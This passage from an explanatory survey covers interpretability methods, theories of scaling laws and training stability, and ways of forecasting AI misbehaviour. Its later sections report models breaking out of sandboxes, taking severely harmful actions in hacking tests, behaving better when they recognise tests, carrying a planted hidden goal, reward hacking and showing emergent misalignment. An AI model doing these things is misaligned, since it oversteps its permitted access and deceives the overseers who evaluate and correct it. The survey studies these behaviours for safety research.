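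Gao thinks the field can measure its progress towards this goal. In one test, researchers replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanation and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room for measurable improvement, but it also shows how far the field is from full understanding.

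Commenters on Gao's essay disagreed about whether the goal is achievable. One argued that a model contains too much detail for any person to understand completely, and that a fully reliable answer to even one question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Another argued that pragmatic methods will work only for a limited time, because developers who train a model to remove a warning sign may teach it to hide the sign. Both could be right, which would leave safety teams with methods that stop working and no complete theory to replace them.

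Gao's team has tried to simplify the problem by training models that are simpler inside. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, such as closing a string in code, the team pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still did the task well. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools*, these circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

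Gao compares OpenAI's sparse models with a well-known circuit from 2022, which GPT-2 uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. That circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels. The sparse models did tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing model, while OpenAI's team could build a new one.

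Later work is divided on how much these circuits explain. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits work differently from the full models. This can happen because the circuit-finding procedure selects a small set of parts that can do the task, while the full model may do it another way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) looked beyond circuits for particular tasks and reported that single parameters seem to have understandable roles.

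Cost is a bigger obstacle. In its summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's team writes that sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that nobody is likely to train a leading model this way. The team has preliminary results from an alternative, which uses "bridges" to translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one. If bridges work at scale, a sparse model could help explain part of an ordinary one, but researchers would have to show that the two compute their answers in the same way.

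### Putting activations into words

The most striking new method of 2026 gives up on tracing mechanisms and has a language model describe activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation vector (the list of activations at one position in one layer) and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the researchers measure success by

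1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation vector)

Always guessing the mean would score 0, and an exact match would score 1. Training the two copies on summaries of text gave a score between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

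They also repeated the carrot couplet on Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

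The method helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

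However, the descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check, not for claims about the model's reasoning. The describing model might also infer something that the activations do not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore do not consider the method mechanistic. Like a probe, it can indicate what a model represents at one point, but not which algorithm produced that representation.

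Asking about activations directly has the same problem. The researchers also trained "activation oracles", which answer questions about an activation vector, and found that small changes in wording shifted the scores by up to 10%. An oracle can also make up an answer that the question suggests. Unprompted descriptions avoid this but are slow, at about 500 tokens per vector, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, a length that an agent's work can easily exceed.

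The descriptions are most convincing when a mechanistic method can check them. In one test, researchers had Opus 4.6 use a tool to compute a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like deception. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with features for numbers ending in 91 active while the model was still reading the question. The graph also showed that the model attended more to its own earlier result than to the tool's. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

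## Deriving the regularities from what happens in training

Circuit tracing can explain how a model reached one answer, but not why the losses of so many models follow the same kind of curve. To explain that, theorists start with assumptions about how networks learn or how text is structured, and try to derive the curve and its exponents. A successful derivation would also show where losses should stop following the curve, as kinetic theory showed where Boyle's law stops holding.

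### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, such as recalling a particular fact or continuing a numbered list. The model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most often used skills first. If k is a skill's place in that order, the share of predictions that need it is

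p(k) = c / k^(a+1)

where c and a are constants. Suppose that each prediction needs one skill, and that the loss on it is higher by h if the model lacks that skill. Once the model has learned the first n skills, its excess loss, meaning the part above the floor, comes from all the rest:

excess loss = h × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …] ≈ (hc/a) × n^(−a)

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−a). The constant a is then the size exponent in the Chinchilla formula.

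The data exponent follows from one more assumption, that a model needs some fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. A training set of D tokens contains about D × p(k) examples of skill k, so the last skill the model can learn is the one for which D × c / n^(a+1) = τ. That makes n proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the excess loss falls as

D^(−a/(1+a))

The data exponent must be smaller than the size exponent because each new skill is rarer than the last. With a = 0.34, learning twice as many skills takes twice as many parameters but 2.5 times as much data.

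The two published fits to the Chinchilla models give this prediction very different support:

| Fit | Size exponent | Predicted data exponent | Fitted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Michaud and colleagues had only the first fit, which they noted was slightly closer to their formula than to theories in which the two exponents are equal. They thought the evidence across studies was too messy to decide between them. The corrected fit agrees well with equal exponents, but their formula's prediction for the data exponent misses by about five standard errors (the standard error is 0.02).

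This does not refute the idea of separate skills, because the assumption about how long each one takes to learn could be wrong. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. If each takes the same time, the number of skills grows in proportion to the length of training, and the two exponents are equal. But both models have trouble if skill frequencies fall as 1/k, as word frequencies roughly do, because they then give a size exponent of zero, which would mean that larger networks are no better.

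Michaud and colleagues also tested their theory on artificial data built to satisfy it. Small networks learned 500 subtasks, each of which was to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an even or an odd number of 1s. The subtasks' frequencies followed the formula with a = 0.4. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. The exponent for training steps was 0.45, whereas the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or 0.29. One reason is that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. A subtask ten times as rare took about 6.5 times as long, but this alone would raise the exponent to only about 0.35.

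The test on real language models was too imprecise to decide much. In the openly released Pythia family, loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so skill frequencies should fall with an exponent of 1.083. To find skills, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that produced similar gradients. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty that the researchers put at 0.2 or more. The result is therefore also consistent with 1.34, the value implied by a size exponent like Chinchilla's.

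The theory is attractive mainly because it reconciles smooth loss curves with sudden abilities, since the average over thousands of small jumps is smooth. In the Pythia models, though, predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, and only some improved at a single one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many skills, but accept that learning might just be gradual.

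*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to models that train repeatedly on the same text. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so the number of parameters and the amount of unique text jointly limit what a model can learn. A larger model should therefore help less when text is scarce, whereas in the Chinchilla formula the benefit of size does not depend on the amount of data.

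### Overlapping features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives the effect of size from superposition. Its toy network must reconstruct a long list of features from a much shorter list of m numbers. In a language model, m would be the width, the number of activations at each position.

The researchers could control how much superposition the network used. With little superposition, the network stored only the most frequent features, and the loss came from the ones it left out. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, the network stored all the features as overlapping directions, and the loss came from interference between them. In a network of width m, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, and the loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls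 as 1/m. This scaling held for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as a few features did not dominate.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the directions for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and the size-dependent part of the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91. They estimated an exponent of 0.88 for the Chinchilla models. Both exponents are near the predicted value of 1.

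The theory does not specify how the total number of parameters grows with width. In the Chinchilla models, it grew as width to the power 2.52, which reflects DeepMind's choice of how deep to make each model. Given that figure, the theory implies a size exponent of 1/2.52, or 0.40, compared with a fitted value of 0.35. Liu and colleagues have no formula for the loss due to limited depth, and they did not study the effect of data. They point out that developers of models above 70 billion parameters seem to have added mostly depth, so the exponent could change at that scale.

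If this account is right, superposition improves models but also makes them harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging it so that smaller models can match larger ones, but doing so might make features harder to find.

### Correlations between distant words

In the most precise derivation so far, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two measurable properties of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. They found that it falls roughly as n^(−β). The second is how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more preceding text. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−γ).

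A model that trains on D tokens can detect a correlation only if it is larger than the random noise in the sample, which is about 1/√D. The longest distance it can use, n*, therefore satisfies

(n*)^(−β) = D^(−1/2), so n* = D^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains there:

excess loss ∝ (n*)^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β))

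For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the context takes 3.4 times as much data. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers of two designs on different amounts of this text, and the measured losses agreed well with both predictions, even though no constant in the formula came from fitting those loss curves.

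The prediction still depends partly on training, because counting every possible context in a text is impossible, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of a well-trained model. They also tested the theory only where the usable context was a few tens of tokens, far below what current models use. In the Wikipedia articles, correlations beyond about 32 tokens weakened at a different rate. The formula implies that the exponent should change once a model has enough data to use those correlations. A fit to small training runs would not predict that change, so checking for it would be a good test of the theory.

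It is still unclear how much of a scaling law comes from the data. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power-law losses even on artificial data with no power law in it, such as random walks on a graph. Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings, and they suspect the architecture and optimizer also matter.

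### Why training does not diverge

Theorists have made more progress on the sharpness limit. With learning rate η, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there, a state called the edge of stability. Training does not diverge, because the instability itself reduces the sharpness.

A loss with two parameters is enough to show how. Suppose that L = ½yx², where x is the position across a valley and y sets how steep the walls are. At the bottom of the valley, the sharpness is y. The gradient is yx for the first parameter and ½x² for the second, so one step gives

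x(new) = (1 − ηy)x

y(new) = y − ½ηx²

With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. Starting just above it, at x = 1 and y = 21, the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Position x | Sharpness y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 21.00 |
| 5 | −1.52 | 20.63 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 19.92 |
| 15 | −1.48 | 19.16 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 18.78 |

At first x swings from side to side by growing amounts, as the simple theory predicts. But each swing also lowers y, and larger swings lower it more. Once y falls below 20, the swings shrink. In a real network, ordinary training keeps pushing the sharpness up, so the cycle repeats.

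*Self-Stabilization* (2022), by Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee, analyses this feedback for general losses. If the parameters are displaced by x from the centre of the oscillation, along the direction u of greatest curvature, the gradient there is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness and ∇L and ∇S are gradients at the centre. The second term causes the oscillation. Averaged over many swings it cancels, because x is as often negative as positive. The third term does not cancel, since x² is always positive, and following it downhill reduces the sharpness.

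The individual swings are chaotic when several directions are unstable at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this problem by predicting only the average path:

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

Here w is the list of parameters and σ² is the average of x². When one direction is unstable, only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η:

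σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / |∇S|²

The numerator measures how strongly ordinary training pushes the sharpness up. In an experiment with a small image classifier, the formula accurately predicted the size of the oscillations, and the calculated path stayed close to the real one. A path calculated without the sharpness term drifted away. The prediction is impressive, but Cohen and colleagues used informal reasoning to derive the formula and relied on experiments to establish that the sharpness stays at the limit.

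Theorists have derived the rise in sharpness only for simplified networks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that sharpness rises only if the sharpness at which training would stabilise is higher than the initial sharpness and the learning rate allows the increase.

The theory also has to be adapted to language models, which train on small random batches of text and use optimizers such as Adam that rescale the step for each parameter. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the limit for Adam as

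(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ sets how much weight Adam gives to earlier gradients, and the limit applies to the curvature after rescaling. At the common setting of 0.9, the limit is 19 times higher than for plain gradient descent.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked more than 3,000 saved versions of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. For each, they replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it at different learning rates. In a typical case, the simulation stayed stable at the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times that rate, so training was close to the limit of stability. Training was often this close to the limit, but not after a large enough cut in the learning rate or in runs with small batches. Cai and colleagues also had to correct for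 directions in which the loss curves downwards, because these make the quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate.

At a larger scale, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports that sharpness rose throughout the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The developers kept lowering the learning rate, which raises the limit on sharpness, so the theory implies this rise.

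### Carrying a learning rate to a larger model

A developer can try hundreds of learning rates on a small model but at most a few on a very large one. Unfortunately, the best rate usually falls as the network gets wider, and simple arithmetic shows why.

Suppose a neuron adds up m inputs of size 1. Its initial weights are random, so the contributions partly cancel, and the total grows only as √m. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes add up. If one step moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 0.26 with 256 inputs and by 4.1 with 4,096. A learning rate that suits the narrow network is therefore too large for the wide one. Dividing the rate by 16, the ratio of the widths, brings the wide network's change back to 0.26.

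Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out rules of this kind for whole networks in 2021. They wrote each learning rate as a constant times a power of the width, and asked which powers still allow useful training when the width is infinite. If training neither blows up nor stalls, it is either "lazy", meaning the activations for a given input hardly change from their random starting values, or "rich", meaning they change substantially, which lets the network learn features. The rules that produce rich training are called the maximal update parameterization, or µP.

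In one experiment that Simon and colleagues describe, the best learning rate for transformers fell as width increased under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under µP. With µP, a developer can therefore tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. This also makes scaling laws more trustworthy, because poor tuning of small models contributed to the wrong advice from Kaplan's team.

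The derivation assumes infinite width, and it does not fully explain why the rules work so well at the widths developers use. Later research suggests that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as it widens and largely determine the best settings.

Similar rules apply to batch size. In plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate barely changes the course of training if the total number of examples stays the same. For optimizers like Adam, the learning rate should rise only with the square root of the batch size.

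### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see these results as the beginning of learning mechanics, their proposed physics of training. They want it to make numerical predictions that experiments can refute, and to specify where it does not apply. Using methods from physics, researchers solve simplified cases exactly, take limits such as infinite width, and look for simple laws in measurements.

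One solvable case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear steps. In the smallest example, a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and it should learn to multiply by s. Write q for the product uv. If u and v start out equal and the steps are very small, gradient descent gives

dq/dt = 2q(s − q)

Progress is slow while q is near zero, then fast, then slow again as q approaches s. Starting from 0.001, q reaches half of s at time 1.04 when s = 4, and at time 3.45 when s = 1. In a larger linear network, s measures the strength of one pattern in the data, so the network learns strong patterns first, each after a period with little visible progress. We can use the equation to predict, before training starts, when the network will learn each pattern.

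A second solvable case keeps the nonlinear steps but assumes that the parameters stay near their starting values. Theorists can then predict the network's test error accurately, and such networks obey scaling laws. But they correspond to the lazy outcome, cannot learn features, and often need much more data than real networks do. No general theory yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their parameters and their data.

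Many theorists hope to bridge the gap with what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that a practical network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather model divides the continuous atmosphere into cells. If so, making a network finite saves computation but usually worsens performance. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nobody could obtain another way.

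One objection is that these solvable systems are far too primitive to explain a modern language model. Simon and colleagues accept that a full explanation will take a long time, but reply that partial theories can be useful earlier, as µP has been. That is a fair defence of the programme's value to engineers, but its value to safety still lies mostly in the future. Their open problems include defining a feature precisely, which interpretability researchers need, and finding out how the pressure towards low sharpness affects what a network learns.

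### Stages of training and singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, tries to explain why a network moves from one kind of solution to another. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero.

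With one parameter w and an extra loss of w², the acceptable range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the extra loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter at the bottom and λ is 1/4. A parameter that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. An ordinary solution with d parameters that all matter has λ = d/2, but solutions in neural networks usually have much lower values because many parameter changes don't affect the loss. The coefficient therefore measures a solution's complexity.

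The theory is Bayesian, which means that it weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they explain the data. With n training examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss per example. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, the totals are 5,092 and 5,361, so the simple solution wins. With 100,000, they are 50,115 and 49,576, and the complex one wins. The preference switches at about 43,000 examples. A gradual increase in data can thus cause an abrupt change in what the model has learned.

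In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small two-layer language model. They moved the parameters randomly around their current values and measured how much the loss rose. They then divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and in later stages formed previous-token heads and induction heads. They could therefore identify the periods in which these circuits formed without using any knowledge of circuits.

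This is good evidence that the coefficient tracks real changes, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of them, because gradient descent follows one path and does not weigh all possible solutions. The researchers identified the stages only after training had finished. To forecast a transition, they would have needed to know the loss and complexity of the next solution before the network found it.

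### Forecasting abilities from theory

None of these theories appears to have predicted a specific ability before it emerged in a large model. The quantization model comes closest to offering a method for predicting abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text, but they do not make a forecast themselves.

The calculation would be simple. Suppose models learn skills needed once in 100 million tokens after training on 1 trillion tokens. If learning time is proportional to rarity, a skill ten times as rare should require 10 trillion tokens. If learning time instead follows the pattern in the artificial subtasks, where rare skills took less time than expected, the skill should require about 6.5 trillion. A safety team might tolerate an error of that size, since it is less than a factor of two.

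Finding the frequency is much harder. Michaud and colleagues' method identifies skills from tokens that a model already predicts well, so it cannot find a skill that no model has learned. A dangerous ability may also combine many common skills in an unusual way, and then the frequency of examples of the whole ability in the training text would be a poor guide.

Researchers could also look for partial progress inside the network. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that networks gradually built internal features before they suddenly mastered a task, even when they saw each training example only once. Howe's alarm for induction heads used the same kind of hidden progress. Both studies used small models and simple tasks, however.

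All the derivations of scaling exponents concern how well a model predicts text. They leave out reinforcement learning and the tools a model can use. Even an exact theory of the pretraining loss would not have shown how Mythos Preview's general improvements would combine into skill at writing exploits.

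## Predicting misbehaviour from behaviour and from internals

Safety teams also need to predict misbehaviour, and a model's abilities are a poor guide to it. A model may be able to break into a company's network but almost never try. Researchers therefore have to estimate how often and in which situations a model will do something harmful. Some extrapolate from its outputs, and others look in its activations for signs of a hidden goal or awareness of being tested.

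### Rare failures at the scale of real use

Small tests can miss failures that are rare but still matter when companies' models answer billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test. Instead of only recording whether each query produced the harmful behaviour, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show it. If the harmful answer is one particular sentence, they can compute p directly from the model's token probabilities, even when p is one in a million. Otherwise they have to estimate p by sampling many answers to the same query.

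Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p, so the researchers fit a line to only the ten highest. They first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a and b are fitted constants and a is negative. Among n queries there should be about one from the top 1/n, so they set S to 1/n and solve for that query's score:

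ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Reversing the conversion gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The result is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same fraction. If that fraction is two thirds, for example, the numbers might look like this:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
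| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Trying each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly find nothing, but a set of 100,000 queries would probably include one that works about once in 60 attempts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values from many distributions follow one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues chose one of the three and fitted its constants to data. Their law therefore has some mathematical support, but it is phenomenological because it includes nothing about the parts of a network.

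The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter most here because they give a developer false confidence.

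The team also tried to forecast misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any prompt would give the misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the small sample had made that choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it has tools and a job to finish.

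The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal breaks this assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. They have checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a day's real use would require forecasting over about six.

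### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The frequency of a failure leaves open whether the model fails in the same way each time. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 13, while another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first is consistently wrong and the second is right on average and unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these with a standard formula:

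error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A misaligned model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have a low value, and a model that failed at random would have a high one.

The researchers usually took at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family. The tests included science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the team controlled for difficulty by comparing long and short answers to the same question. The longer ones were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

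Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining error became less consistent.

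Incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. For example, if a larger model reduces bias² from 0.15 to 0.03 and variance from 0.05 to 0.04, total error falls from 0.20 to 0.07 while incoherence rises from 25% to 57%.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. They point out that random errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, though they did not test a mechanism. Averaging the results of E attempts divides the variance by E, which helps with exam questions but not with actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

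Their forecast has an important exception when training rewards the wrong thing. In that case, the researchers expect the resulting consistent error to remain while the other kinds shrink. They did not think this had happened in training for the tasks they studied, which had clear right answers. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, is a common way for training to reward the wrong thing.

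### Rates that do not follow ability

Misbehaviour does not rise or fall steadily with ability, so forecasters cannot simply extend a trend line, as they do for capabilities. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model's actions. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its more capable successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%.

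In September 2026 Anthropic published results for eight models in two other simulated settings. One was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data, but the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. The other consisted of ordinary technical tasks that models could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
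|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Someone who knew only the first five figures for the hacking exercise would have expected the next models to be even worse. The two tests also rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the sandbox test, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. The sandbox result doesn't guarantee that the model will stay inside other sandboxes, because Anthropic also reports that an outside partner saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox and read files beyond it.

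The pattern is irregular partly because developers change the training once they have measured a kind of misbehaviour, whereas they don't try to make their models less capable. A forecast of the next model's rate of misbehaviour therefore has to include a guess about what its developer knows and will fix, which neither a trend curve nor a circuit analysis can provide.

### Suppressing awareness of the test

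A low rate can also mean that the model has recognised the test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its 3.1% harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Internals helped with this problem before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In Anthropic's tests of harmful behaviour, the model scored 0%, but it often recognised the scenarios as artificial. Researchers can look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to this recognition by comparing two sets of prompts:

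v = (average activations on prompts that look like tests) − (average activations on prompts that look like real use)

Researchers then subtract a multiple of the vector v from the activations while the model runs. When Anthropic used this kind of steering to suppress evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

This is one of the clearest cases in which access to activations changed a safety assessment, because the misbehaviour rate measured from outputs alone had been zero. The method required very little mechanistic understanding, only examples of the two kinds of prompt and a subtraction. As with other steering vectors, how the change produced the behaviour remained unknown.

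Without that knowledge, the 8% is harder to interpret. Subtracting a direction may also weaken something else, such as general caution, and any strong disturbance can make a model behave oddly. Comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same strength helps rule out a general disturbance, but not the weakening of something else. The 8% is more useful as evidence that the 0% depended on the test than as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

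The correction may go the other way for another model. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 treated at least part of the situation as fake in every run where it did something severely harmful. Recognising a test seems to have improved Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, whereas concluding that nothing was real seems to have made Mythos 5 more likely to do harm. Suppressing evaluation awareness could therefore raise the rate of misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and lower it in Mythos 5.

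### A search for a planted goal

A model might also have a goal that no test reveals. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted such a goal in a model and asked four teams to find it. They first trained the model on documents about errors in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. One invented error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It learned to exploit the others described in the documents too, even though this training had never rewarded it for doing so.

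The teams did not know the goal or how the model had acquired it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the goal.

The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tried to get the model to reveal its goal. Since these teams had both the weights and the data, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The data were unusually helpful because the documents described the reward models' errors in plain language, so a person could learn a great deal about the goal by reading them, without knowing anything about the network.

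Because only four teams took part, the result is modest evidence that auditors need more than chat access to a model, and weaker evidence for any particular method. A fairer comparison would give one group only the weights and another only the data. Internals might be more useful for finding a goal that arose by accident, since no document in the data would describe it.

### Emergent misalignment

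In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues unexpectedly produced a change of this kind when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model selected questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the code alone could not explain it.

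Researchers discovered the effect by looking at behaviour, and work on internals followed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on incorrect answers in other fields, during reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training. The OpenAI researchers used an SAE to find features for what they called misaligned personas. Strengthening the most important one, a "toxic persona" feature, made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Further fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data also reversed the effect, even when the data was unrelated to alignment.

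These results suggest why training on harmful answers in a narrow area changes the model's behaviour broadly. During pretraining, the model learns to represent many kinds of character because it has to predict what they will say. A villain would give harmful answers, so training on them strengthens the features that represent villains, and those features affect the model's answers on every topic.

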